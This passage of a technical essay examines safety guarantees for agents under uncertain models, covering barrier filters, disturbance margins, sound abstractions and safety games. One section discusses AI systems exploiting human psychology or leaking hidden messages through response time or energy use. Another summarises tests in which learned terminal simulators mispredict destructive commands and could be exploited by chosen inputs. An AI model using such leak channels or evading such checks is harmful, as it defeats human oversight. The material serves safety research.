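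They demonstrate the method on a simulated point mass that follows a 45-second path past a circular obstacle of radius 1.5. With $\alpha = 5$ and no delay, an ordinary barrier filter steers around the obstacle. With a delay of 0.13 seconds, its commands oscillate and the mass cuts slightly into the obstacle. The modified filter, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an $F$ meant to cover any delay up to 0.13 seconds, takes a wider path and stays clear. They fitted $F$ to ten sample delays, so the bound is not strictly proven for the delays in between. The example shows how the method works, but one obstacle and one delay are a limited test.

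In the load example the worst possible $w$ is $1/(2\lambda)$, and the condition turns into a new cap:

$$u \le \alpha(1-x) - \frac{1}{4\lambda} - \lambda z^2.$$

A small $\lambda$ reserves a large margin through the middle term. A large $\lambda$ gives the last term a large weight, and since $z$ depends on $u$, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality. Seiler and colleagues report the same trade-off and note that a solution may not exist even when the inputs are unlimited.

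If $F$ multiplies the command by a constant $D$, a permitted command exists at full load only if $D \le 1$. With a larger $D$, the error can exceed the command, so the designer can't rule out that withdrawing jobs will raise the load. If the true gain is 5 and the model assumes 1, the error settles at four times any steady command, so the method fails near capacity. Buch and colleagues avoid this in their memoryless case by centering the model on the middle of the range of possible gains. With an assumed gain of 3, the error is at most two-thirds of the command's predicted effect.

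The constraint also holds only if the agent's own commands cause $w$. If other clients send jobs while the agent does nothing, $w$ is positive while $u$ and $z$ are zero, and the constraint fails immediately. Such influences need a separate bound, as disturbances.

### Time-scale separation

Another approach is to assume that the hidden dynamics are fast. Engineers then treat the missing variable as if it reaches its resting value instantly and design the filter for the resulting simpler model. In the load example, setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $y = Gu$ and brings back $\dot x = Gu$. This approach requires *time-scale separation*, meaning that the hidden variable must be much faster than the rest of the system. Control theorists have long used time-scale separation to study stability, under the name singular perturbation.

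*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) gives conditions under which a barrier certificate for the simple model carries over to the full system. For each state and input, the fast variable must have a resting value to which it returns exponentially, and the simple model must satisfy the barrier condition with some margin $\eta$. Under these and some smoothness assumptions, the guarantee holds for every $\varepsilon$ below some threshold, but on a smaller set that also limits how far the fast variable may be from its resting value. This set grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The same happens in the load example, where $k$ grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon$, so the condition $y \le k(1-x)$ excludes less.

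For the paper's small test system, with $\eta = 0.5$, the proof gives a threshold of 0.101. The paper also simulates a two-joint robot arm, with the electrical inertia of its motors as $\varepsilon$, and tests ten values from 0.001 to 0.035 with the same controller. The arm stayed within its limits at the smaller values but violated them at the larger ones, even though the controller had a built-in margin.

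Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, allow both unknown constants and fast hidden dynamics. They assume that the constants lie in a known set, and they widen the safety margin to cover the error in the current estimate. Their threshold for $\varepsilon$ rises with the margin and falls as the fast variable's resting value becomes more sensitive to the command. In the load example the resting value is $Gu$, so the sensitivity is $G$, which fits the finding that the product $G\varepsilon$ is what matters. Their main guarantee holds only after a short settling period. To extend it to the start, they need the system to begin either far enough inside the safe set or with the fast variable near its resting value.

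### When people and programs break the assumptions

All of these methods need the hidden dynamics to settle down in a way that someone can bound in advance. Software doesn't always settle this way. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. If a client gets no answer within 9 seconds, it tries again, up to three times. The simulation raises the arrival rate to 20 per second for 200 seconds, then returns it to 9.5. The queue is still full 600 seconds later, even though the server handled the same arrival rate well before the spike.

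The missing variable here is the number of requests waiting to retry. A queue of about 100 can grow or drain depending on that number. A textbook queue model without retries predicts that, when arrivals are slower than service, a full queue empties in time proportional to its length, so a certificate based on that model would wrongly guarantee recovery. Alvaro and colleagues reproduced the failure by adding retries to their model as a second state variable, and they report that models with at most three servers and queues are enough to reproduce many such incidents. A missing variable can be added this way, but only if someone knows to look for it.

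Retries also make the gain unpredictable. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that handles 35 requests per step while clients send 30 and a program resends unanswered requests every four steps. A brief surge does no harm, but a bigger one leaves a backlog that grows without limit even after the clients return to 30. An engineer who measured the gain on a quiet day would find no amplification, because requests that get prompt answers cause no retries. The server and the retrying program are each stable alone, and the fault appears only when they are connected. According to the paper, such faults are hard to find, and locating them often takes a post-mortem.

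A retry storm also violates the assumption in both time-scale theorems that the fast variable returns to a single value after any push. A large enough push leaves the system stuck in another state. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't fix this, because the backlog sustains itself even without the agent. Changing the service or its clients did help in these simulations. Alvaro and colleagues got a quick recovery by throttling arrivals to 8 per second, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that handling original requests before retries can remove the problem.

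With people, often nobody knows how long the memory lasts. Suppose the other clients are customers who take about a week to change their habits. With a gain of 1 and $\varepsilon$ equal to one week, the condition $4\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$ limits $\alpha$ to a quarter per week, and an agent that starts with an empty service needs more than three weeks to bring it to half capacity. This is slow but workable. If the customers might remember for a day or for a year, the designer has to plan for the year or give up the guarantee. Learning the time scale during operation is possible only if its effects can be observed before they cause harm.

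New participants can also change the gain. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the design is safe up to a gain of 5, which corresponds to the agent plus four clients that copy it. With five copying clients the overshoot is less than 0.1%, and with ten it is about 6%, so the guarantee fails gradually in this example.

But suppose the newcomers copy the clients that copy the agent, rather than the agent itself. Their reaction adds a second lag after the first. If it is equally long and the total gain is still 5, the equation for the exponents becomes $s(\varepsilon s + 1)^2 + G\alpha = 0$, whose solutions are all real when $6.75\,G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$. The old design satisfied $4G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$ with equality, so it fails this test, and the load peaks at about 105%. The designer's bound on $G\varepsilon$ is still correct, but the inequality it was meant for no longer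 applies.

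## Safety margins against bounded disturbances

Other clients also send jobs for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that the model includes only as an unknown input. For the online service, the model becomes $\dot x = u + d$, and the designer assumes that the size of $d$ never exceeds some bound $D$. This assumption is much weaker than a model of the clients because the designer does not need to know why $d$ changes or what it will do next.

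### Input-to-state safety

Suppose the filter still caps $u$ at $\alpha(1-x)$. The remaining room $h = 1 - x$ then satisfies

$$\dot h = -u - d \ge -\alpha h - D.$$

The right side is zero at $h = -D/\alpha$, so by Nagumo's argument the load can never exceed $1 + D/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ per minute and $D = 0.2$ per minute, the load can reach 120% of capacity. In the earlier example, where $\alpha$ was 0.5 and a customer added load at 0.1 per minute, the load would also eventually reach 120%.

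A system is *input-to-state safe* if a somewhat larger set stays forward invariant under disturbances, and the extra size shrinks to zero as $D$ does. In *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, Kolathaya and Ames (2018) write the larger set as all $x$ with $h(x) + \gamma(D) \ge 0$, where $\gamma$ is strictly increasing and $\gamma(0) = 0$. When $\alpha$ is a constant, $\gamma(D)$ is the largest reduction in $\dot h$ that the disturbance can cause, divided by $\alpha$. Engineers had long left a buffer for delays and sensing errors, but according to Kolathaya and Ames, they had no method for calculating its size.

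Input-to-state safety also covers disturbances whose bound is unknown in advance. Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, contrasts it with robust barrier functions, which keep the original set safe but need a known bound. Under input-to-state safety, the state may leave the original set, and the violation grows with the actual disturbance. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) adds that the largest violation up to any moment depends only on the disturbance up to that moment. The certificate therefore covers a larger set, which *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) calls "an inflation" of the safe set. If a service crashes at 101% load, a proof that its load stays below 120% does not rule out a crash.

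Xu and colleagues had already proved a robustness result in 2015, using the fact that the barrier condition can also hold outside the safe set. There $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and $h$ has to rise, which moves the state back toward the set. If the disturbance is zero on the boundary and grows slowly enough outside it, the original set stays invariant. For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the other customers add nothing at full load, but add load at 0.3 times the overload once the service is past capacity. An overloaded service still recovers, at 70% of its usual speed. If the disturbance does not vanish at the boundary but is small enough, the state is attracted to a larger set, whose size increases with the disturbance. The result shows that suitable limits on the disturbance exist but doesn't give their values for a given system.

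These limits can be tight. In an example from Kolathaya and Ames, the system is $\dot x = -x + x^2u$ and the safe set is $x \le 2$. With $u = 0$ the state decays toward zero, so doing nothing is safe, and it remains safe under a constant input disturbance of less than 0.5. But if the disturbance is 1 and the state starts at 2, the state goes to infinity in about 0.7 time units, because the factor $x^2$ amplifies the disturbance as $x$ grows. Kolathaya and Ames add a term to the controller, here $-x^2$, that acts most strongly where the input affects $h$ most. They prove that $x$ then stays below $2 + D^2/4$.

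### What the margin costs

To keep the load at or below 100%, the designer can subtract $D$ in the filter:

$$u \le \alpha(1-x) - D.$$

The worst disturbance now only cancels the subtraction, so $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ and the original guarantee holds again. Without a disturbance, however, the load settles at $1 - D/\alpha$, where the cap is zero. With $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 0.2$, this leaves 20% of the capacity unused.

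The rule also makes the agent withdraw jobs at up to 0.2 per minute when the service is full, and the agent must be able to keep doing so for as long as the disturbance lasts. If the other customers add load continuously at 0.2 per minute, their jobs alone fill the service in five minutes. The agent then has no jobs left to withdraw, and no filter on its actions can help. A bound on the rate of outside load is therefore not enough, and the designer also needs a bound on the total. If the other customers never use more than 70% of the service, the agent can keep its own jobs below 30%, and no bound on the rate of outside load is needed.

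Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, tested fixed safety margins on a simulated truck following another vehicle. The controller's model left out drag, engine behavior and delays, which the simulator included. The vehicle ahead braked from 15 metres per second to a stop. Without a margin, the truck avoided a crash but came closer than its safe distance. A weak fixed margin also let it come too close. A stronger one kept it at a safe distance, but the truck then left a larger gap even at constant speed, which would probably encourage other drivers to cut in, according to the paper.

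Their solution is a margin that shrinks with distance from the boundary, which let the truck keep its safe distance without leaving a large gap in steady driving. The same idea works for the online service. Suppose the filter subtracts $D\,e^{-10(1-x)}$ instead of $D$. At full load this still equals $D$, so the load can't pass 100%. With no disturbance, the load now settles at about 91.5%, leaving 8.5% of capacity unused instead of 20%.

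### Margins and hidden lag

A designer could also raise $\alpha$. If the load responds to the agent's commands at once, raising $\alpha$ to 5 cuts the excess $D/\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.04, so the load never passes 104% even if the designer subtracts nothing. But with the hidden lag of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ minutes from the last section and a gain of 1, the condition $4G\alpha\varepsilon \le 1$ fails, since the left side is 4. A service that starts empty then peaks at 116% with no disturbance and at about 121% with a steady disturbance of 0.2, slightly worse than the 120% limit at $\alpha = 1$.

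Increasing $\alpha$ reduces the effect of disturbances, but too large an $\alpha$ allows overshoot from lag. The largest $\alpha$ that satisfies the lag condition is 1.25, which reduces the excess only to 0.16. In general, this design can't reduce the excess below $4\varepsilon D$, so a designer who doesn't know the lag can't determine how much margin is enough.

The fading margin has the same weakness. Near full load, its cap falls three times as steeply as the plain cap with $\alpha = 1$, so the filter behaves as if $\alpha$ were 3. With the lag of 0.2 minutes and a steady disturbance of 0.2, the load oscillates around 100% instead of approaching it from below. The fading margin tolerated the real delays in the truck simulation, so the conflict doesn't always cause a failure. But the theory treats delay as a disturbance of bounded size, and the error from a delay depends on how sharply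 the controller changes its own commands.

### Robust barriers since 2024

Recent work has extended these methods to machines that are harder to control, such as humanoid robots with bounded input disturbances (*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, 2026). The methods still depend on $D$. Wang, Xiao and Zhang (2025) observe in *Disturbance Rejection Control Barrier Functions* that almost all robust designs need a known bound. Designs that plan for the worst case often keep the system far from the limit, and a large bound may leave the filter with no permitted command.

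One version of the filter works without a known bound on the disturbance. Its margin grows without limit as the state nears the boundary, so it eventually exceeds any bounded disturbance. In a simulation where a car had to stay at least 10 metres behind another under random disturbances, an ordinary barrier filter let the gap fall below 10 metres, while the new filter kept it at 10 metres or more. The proof assumes that the controller can apply inputs of any size, so it gives no guarantee for an agent with a limited withdrawal rate. The method is also undefined on the boundary. A larger disturbance moves the system closer to the boundary, where the margin is steepest, and this makes a hidden lag more dangerous.

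van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, deal with limited inputs but go back to a known bound. They start from a backup plan, which for the load example might be to withdraw jobs as fast as possible until the service is half empty. The filter predicts where this plan would lead from the current state and surrounds the prediction with a tube that contains every trajectory the disturbance could cause. It keeps the system in states from which the whole tube is safe. The general formula for the width of the tube after time $\tau$ is

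$$\frac{D}{L}\left(e^{L\tau} - 1\right),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the system's velocity changes with its state. With $D = 0.2$ and $L = 1$ per minute, the width is 0.34 after one minute and 3.8 after three, almost four times the capacity of the service. If the backup plan draws nearby trajectories together, the width levels off instead. The method therefore suits systems with a reliable way to calm down, such as the rotating spacecraft in one of the paper's two simulations.

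### Where the bound comes from

The mathematics assumes $D$, so the guarantee for the real system is only as good as the reasons for believing $D$. Machine-safety engineers have good reasons, because their bounds are based on physical limits. ISO 13855, the international standard for how far safeguards must be from a dangerous machine, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the machine takes half a second to stop, the sensor that detects people must be at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for reach. People can run faster than 1.6 metres per second, but their speed has a physical limit that won't change from year to year. The truck simulation uses a similar bound. It assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. Braking reached 8 in the recorded emergency stop, and tires can't grip the road much harder than that.

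Nothing comparable limits how quickly customers move to a service after a competitor fails, or how many voters change their minds after a scandal. Programs have physical limits, such as the speed of a network connection, but these are usually too far above normal traffic to be useful as $D$. An operator can sometimes create a bound by refusing requests above a quota. Whether $D$ holds then depends on the quota working, which an engineer can check, instead of on how people behave.

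If no physical limit or quota bounds the disturbance, the designer has to estimate $D$ from past behavior. Suppose the outside influence on the service exceeds $D = 0.2$ on one day in a thousand, independently of other days. The chance of no exceedance in 1,000 days is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For that chance to be 95%, the daily probability has to be about 1 in 19,500. To be 95% confident of this from records alone, the designer would need about 58,000 days (160 years) without an exceedance, and customers' behavior will change in that time.

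How much larger $D$ has to be depends on how quickly bigger disturbances become rarer. If disturbances follow a bell curve around zero, raising $D$ from 0.2 to 0.25 makes exceedances 19.5 times rarer. If the distribution has a heavy tail, so that a disturbance ten times as large is only a hundred times as rare, $D$ has to be 0.88 for the same reduction, and at $\alpha = 1$ the filter leaves 88% of the service unused when there is no disturbance. A few hundred days of records contain almost no observations from the range where the two distributions differ, so the designer has to choose between these margins largely without evidence.

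In practice, bad days also tend to cluster, because one event, such as the failure of a competitor, affects many days. For a given rate of bad days, clustering improves the chance of getting through 1,000 days without any, but it also makes bad periods last longer.

A disturbance that exceeds the margin is less serious than these figures suggest, because input-to-state safety limits the resulting overload. Suppose the filter subtracts 0.2, $\alpha$ is 1, and a disturbance of 0.3 arrives when the service is full. The load can rise to at most 110%, or about 106% if the disturbance lasts only a minute. That may be acceptable for a service that only slows down when overloaded.

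### Disturbances that respond to the agent

So far $d$ has been independent of what the agent does. But other customers may notice when the agent withdraws jobs and fill the space it leaves. Suppose they can add up to $\kappa$ jobs for every job the agent withdraws, on top of the ordinary disturbance $D$. At full load the agent then has to withdraw at a rate $v$ with $v \ge D + \kappa v$, which means

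$$v \ge \frac{D}{1-\kappa}.$$

With $D = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the agent has to withdraw at 0.4 per minute. With $\kappa = 0.9$ it needs 2 per minute, and if $\kappa$ is 1 or more, no rate is enough. The disturbance is still bounded when each reaction is smaller than the action that caused it ($\kappa < 1$). This is the simplest form of a *small-gain condition*.

The condition also applies when two systems disturb each other. Lyu, Xu and Hong (2020), in *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems*, start from two input-to-state safe systems and treat each as a disturbance to the other. A violation in one system can cause a violation in the other, which feeds back to the first. The combined system is input-to-state safe if a violation always shrinks around this loop and a matching condition holds on the positive side of $h$. In their worked example the two gains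 are 0.96 and 0.64, so a violation comes back at 0.6144 of its original size.

Suppose two copies of the online service each have an agent with its own filter, with $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 0.2$. When one service is overloaded, its clients send copies of their jobs to the other at $\kappa$ times the overload per minute. Each service alone stays below 120%. Together, if both start within capacity, the worst overload is

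$$\frac{D}{\alpha - \kappa},$$

provided that $\kappa$ is less than $\alpha$. For $\kappa = 0.5$ both services can reach 140%, and for $\kappa = 0.9$ they can reach 300%. For $\kappa \ge 1$ there is no limit, although each filter still has a valid certificate for its own service.

*Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) extends the theorem to networks of any size. Violations have to shrink around every closed loop of influence. This condition only concerns states at or beyond the safety boundary, so it doesn't matter how the parts affect each other when all of them are strictly inside it. Wang, Liu and Jiang use the theorem to prove the safety of groups of robots in which each robot pushes away from its neighbors and from obstacles only when it gets too close. Engineers had already used such controllers successfully in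 experiments, but Wang, Liu and Jiang found no earlier analysis of when they are safe, and for some settings there are counterexamples.

The designer of a group of robots chooses how strongly each one pushes, so the gains are known. The operator of an online service has to estimate how strongly clients react to an overload, and these reactions may change with the size of the overload. In the retry simulations of the last section, a small surge died out and a larger one grew without limit. Suppose that in the example with two services, $\kappa$ is 0.5 while the overload is below 30% and 2 above that. The formula then holds only for $D$ up to 0.15. If a steady disturbance of 0.2 hits both services, the overload passes 30% and keeps growing, even though a designer who measured $\kappa$ during small overloads would have calculated a load limit of 140%.

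## Conservative models that allow for ignorance

The designer in the two-service example assumed a single value of $\kappa$, although the clients reacted more strongly to large overloads. A more cautious designer could let $\kappa$ take any value from 0.5 to 2. That model would no longer imply the 140% load limit, or any other, but it would be correct. When critics object that nobody can describe the world accurately, advocates of guarantees reply that a cautious model like this one only has to allow what the world does, and can leave most other questions open.

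### Soundness without completeness

A model is *sound* if everything that follows from it is true of the real system, and *complete* if every truth about the system follows from it. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) argues that a safety guarantee needs soundness above all. Her example is a model that implies only that a temperature will stay below 50. The model is too weak to predict the temperature, but it is enough to prove safety if the equipment is safe up to 60.

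A proof that every trajectory in the model stays safe also applies to the real system, because the real trajectory is one of them. But the proof can fail even when the real system is safe, because the model may also contain unsafe trajectories that the real system never follows.

A sound model can even leave out state variables. Dalrymple and colleagues define a *sound abstraction* through a relation between real states and model states. Whenever the real system can step from one state to another, the model must allow a step between the corresponding model states. By induction, an invariant of the model then holds for the real system. In the hidden-lag example, a model without the rate $y$ is sound if it lets the load change at any rate $y$ can take. But if $y$ can reach 1 per minute, the model allows a service at 90% load to pass 100% after six seconds whatever the agent commands, because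 it no longer connects the rate to those commands.

Designers can represent ignorance in a model in two main ways. A model with *nondeterminism* lists the possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, and the proof must cover every outcome listed. A model with *imprecise probability* uses a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the proof must hold for every distribution in the set.

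Imprecise probability can allow for ignorance without making a requirement much stricter. In the last section, a 95% chance of 1,000 days without an excessive disturbance required a daily probability of about 1 in 19,500, assuming that the days were independent. Suppose the designer knows only that the probability on any day is at most 1 in 20,000, and knows nothing about how bad days cluster. The chance of at least one bad day is at most the sum of the daily chances, which is 5%. The 95% guarantee therefore holds for every distribution that fits this bound, and the daily requirement is only slightly stricter than it was under independence. Finding evidence for the daily probability is as hard as before.

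### Ammann's examples and concessions

Ammann applies this reasoning to Dickson's claim that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body. She argues that to guarantee a virus cannot infect a person, scientists only need to examine pairs of one viral protein and one human cell-surface protein. For each pair, they model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres and check whether the viral protein can get the virus into the cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone.

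The test would also reject some gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann suggests that laboratories then develop antibodies against each suspicious protein and refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody works. She says all this is too hard for current technology.

Her argument replaces a simulation of the whole body with a much smaller biological claim, that a virus can enter a cell only through such a pair. If there is another route, the model is unsound and the test could pass a dangerous virus. Still, biologists can investigate this claim in a way they cannot investigate a model of everything a virus might do. The guarantee covers only human infection, so a sequence that destroys crops would pass.

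Another of Ammann's examples doesn't show soundness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but as she acknowledges, the simplification's error has no certified limit.

She also says the method works best for systems that scientists understand well and that chaotic behavior does not dominate, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. She considers it less suitable when the outcome depends on individual people whose actions do not average out. She doesn't recommend it for building safe chatbots either, because natural language is so open that a formal definition of safety seems out of reach.

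The condition about averaging is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the service has four large customers, each active half the time and using a quarter of the capacity when active. All four are active together one time in 16, and the service is then full. With 10,000 customers who each use one ten-thousandth of the capacity, the average load is still 50%, but a load above 55% is so unlikely that nobody would ever see it. These figures assume that customers act independently. If a rival's failure or a news story makes all 10,000 active at once, the service is full again.

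One commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the framework paper was drafted, called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". The commenter also complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI systems to argue that they are necessary. The complaint is fair for any single guarantee. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up, especially if they secured power grids, water supplies and other critical infrastructure.

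The research programme that Ammann now directs at ARIA is starting with systems that people design. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. According to ARIA, one of the guiding questions in the programme's thesis is still how to expand the types of systems that people can formally model.

### A sound model of human psychology

Ammann writes that guarantees should cover AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology. Another commenter, who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

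Listing what each person might do, as the framework paper suggests, doesn't solve the problem. Ten people with five possible actions each give about 9.8 million combinations at a single step. More importantly, the list would have to include anything a persuasive AI system could talk people into, which the modeler doesn't know.

A third commenter found the outline of an answer in Ammann's post, which proposes checking that a solution is both correct and the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit and leaves no room for a hidden message. The commenter also assumed that people are psychologically safe from any attack of fewer than $N$ bits, so they could use the system up to $N$ times.

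The model is simple enough to verify. The state is the number of bits released so far, and a counter that stops at $N$ keeps it within the limit. The hard part is showing that people are safe below $N$ bits. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for $N$ and that it would probably depend on time, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than 1,000 in a year. The AI system might also leak information through its response time or energy use, and it could affect people's minds through drugs or disease without sending them any messages.

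Even with a known $N$, this scheme would rule out most of what people want from an AI agent. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a hundred-word email uses several hundred bits, and there is no single correct way to write it. The person who raised the challenge asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI systems could do only tasks with provably correct and unique solutions, but the proposed answer doesn't include an estimate.

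### How much ignorance an agent can afford

For the online service, the price of ignorance is easy to calculate. Suppose the agent can now cancel other customers' jobs as well as its own, so it can change the load at any rate between $-1$ and $1$ of capacity per minute. The other customers can change it at any rate up to $W$ in either direction, and the model makes no assumption about when or why. It allows

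$$F(x,u) = [\,u - W,\; u + W\,].$$

At full load, the barrier condition has to hold for the worst of these rates, so the agent needs $u \le -W$. Its fastest permitted rate of removal is 1, so an invariant set exists only if $W \le 1$. If $W$ is larger, the other customers can raise the load at $W - 1$ per minute even while the agent removes jobs as fast as possible. From a starting load $x_0$, the time until the service may exceed its capacity is

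$$T = \frac{1 - x_0}{W - 1}.$$

With $W = 1.25$ and an empty service at the start, $T$ is four minutes, and no strategy can guarantee safety for longer. The viability kernel is empty, so a guarantee of permanent safety covers no starting state. The guarantee lasts forever at $W = 1$ but only 100 minutes at $W = 1.01$.

A designer can sometimes avoid this by adding a fact to the model. Suppose the customers can still add load at 1.25 per minute, but never more than $0.3 + 0.5t$ in any period of $t$ minutes, and the agent removes jobs at full speed whenever the load is 90% or more. After $t$ minutes above 90%, the customers have added at most the smaller of $1.25t$ and $0.3 + 0.5t$, and the agent has removed $t$. The load can therefore rise by at most 0.1, which happens after 0.4 minutes, so it never exceeds 100%.

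The guarantee is permanent again, and the agent can add jobs whenever the load is below 90%. But the model is sound only if the new fact is true, which is easier to ensure if the operator enforces it with a quota, as with the bound $D$. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether anyone can find facts like this one that are reliable and strong enough to be useful.

### What a finite-horizon guarantee is worth

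A *finite-horizon guarantee* promises safety only up to a stated time. For a horizon of $T$ minutes, the service needs a safe set that starts small and widens as the deadline approaches:

$$x(t) \le 1 - (W-1)(T-t).$$

If the agent removes jobs at full speed whenever the load reaches this line, the load cannot cross it, because in the worst case the load rises at $W - 1$, the same rate as the line. With $W = 1.25$ and a two-minute horizon, the load must start at or below 50%.

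A two-minute guarantee covers the whole dangerous period if the operator can bring extra servers online within that time. If the servers take ten minutes, the guarantee covers only the first two, and the service could fail during the other eight. A short horizon is also enough for a task such as a single payment or a braking maneuver, provided that its consequences end when the task does. Sending an email does not always meet this condition, because the reader may act on it weeks later.

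Ammann thinks that even short guarantees could be very useful, and she quotes the framework paper's suggestion of deploying an AI system for a limited period and shutting it down if nobody can verify it for the next. Shutting down works for a machine that is safe when it stops, but in the load example the other customers keep sending jobs after the agent shuts down, so stopping it makes things worse. A fallback that actively controls the system, such as a backup controller, avoids this problem only if it has enough power to keep the system safe.

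Renewing the guarantee has a similar limit. After one minute, the designer can issue a new two-minute guarantee if the load is at or below 50% again, but the model doesn't ensure that it will be. The service can run for years on renewed guarantees if customers usually behave better than the worst case, but its long-run safety then depends on their behavior rather than on the proof.

### Learned models and average accuracy

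Some researchers would like AI systems to learn the model themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by the safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, just above having no explicit model, and a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws is at level 4.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) tested two such learned simulators, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. These language models predict what a computer terminal will show after a command, so an agent could use them to check a command before running it. The researchers had another language model write 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories they expected to cause errors. They ran each script in an isolated environment limited to 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. A predicted output counted as correct only if it matched the real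 output exactly.

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the output correctly for 48% of the scripts and Code World Model for 23%. The lowest accuracy was 5%, for Qwen-AgentWorld on scripts that depend on the outside environment, such as the state of a network connection. The headline figure of failures in up to 95% of cases comes from this result. Many of these failures would do no harm, since a wrong timestamp counts as a failure just as a missed deletion does. Imgrund and colleagues did not publish a complete attack on a working agent, and they knew of no publicly available agent system that relies on such simulators.

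One of their examples shows how a misprediction could do damage. A cleanup script deletes the contents of a folder inside a workspace, and it reads the workspace's location from a variable. The simulator assumes that the variable is set, as it usually is on the automated build service where such scripts run. On the agent's own machine the variable is empty, so the script deletes system programs instead.

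Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted 91% of *exit codes*, the numbers with which programs report success or failure. Always predicting success would have scored 87%, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally. The other 88 failed or exceeded the time or memory limit, and Qwen-AgentWorld was wrong on more than half of these, which are the cases a safety check needs to catch.

In a separate test with a one-hour limit, both simulators underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. They often predicted that scripts designed to take a long time would finish in less than a second, but 21% of these scripts had not finished after an hour.

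The scripts were deliberately difficult, so these percentages do not measure how the simulators perform on everyday commands. Even a much higher average would not make them sound, because soundness requires the real outcome to be among the predicted ones every time. If a simulator were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, an agent that ran 500 commands would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one wrong prediction. An attacker could cause errors more often than chance by choosing commands that the simulator gets wrong. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that learned models usually contain neither explicit limits on their own uncertainty nor the conditions under which a safety claim holds.

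A model can also be sound without predicting the exact outcome. In one test script, three processes race to write the letters X, Y and Z. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, but the real order was YXZ. A sound model would allow all six orders, and the agent would run the script only if it was harmless in each of them. Imgrund and colleagues suggest running the simulator several times and comparing the results, which can reveal that an outcome is uncertain. But they note that language models choose random outcomes in a biased way, and no number of runs guarantees that a dangerous order will appear.

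## Treating other people and programs as adversaries

A sound model of the online service lists what the other customers can do, but not which of those things they will do. A designer can deal with this by assuming that they always do whatever is worst for the agent. This turns the model into what control theorists call a *reachability game*, in which the agent chooses actions to stay in the safe set and an opponent, who stands for everyone else, chooses actions to force it out. If the agent can win from some state against a perfect opponent, it is also safe there against customers who are careless, who adapt to its behavior or who want to harm it, so the designer doesn't have to predict which kind they are.

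### Computing the winning states

The states from which the agent can win form the viability kernel. When there are finitely many states, a short algorithm finds them. Let $K_0$ be the set of all acceptable states. Each pass keeps only the states from which the agent has an action that leads back into the set whatever the opponent does:

$$K_{i+1} = \{x \in K_i : \text{for some action } a \text{ and every response } b,\ \mathrm{next}(x,a,b) \in K_i\}.$$

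The algorithm stops when a pass removes no states. From every remaining state the agent can stay in the set for one more turn, and therefore forever. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) describes this version. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) instead starts with the unsafe states and keeps adding states from which the opponent can force the game into the set collected so far. The result is the *attractor* of the unsafe states. The agent wins from every state outside it by moving to any other winning state. The calculation is fast, and according to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), its running time grows in proportion to the number of possible moves.

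### A game with open obligations

Suppose the agent handles orders for a small firm, and the state is the number of open obligations, from 0 to 4. Having four would breach a contract, so state 4 is forbidden. Each turn the agent may clear one obligation, and then other people may add some.

If the others can add at most one per turn, the agent can stay safe forever starting from any state between 0 and 3. With three open, the agent clears one, and the others can only bring the count back to three.

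If the others can add two per turn, the kernel is empty after three passes. From state 3, the agent clears one and the others add two, which brings the count to 4, so the first pass removes state 3 and leaves {0, 1, 2}. From state 2, the count can rise to 3, which is no longer in the set, so the second pass leaves {0, 1}. From either of these, the count can rise to 2, so the third pass removes both and the guarantee is vacuous. The number of the pass that removes a state is also the number of turns the opponent needs to force a breach from it, which is one for state 3, two for state 2, and three for states 0 and 1.

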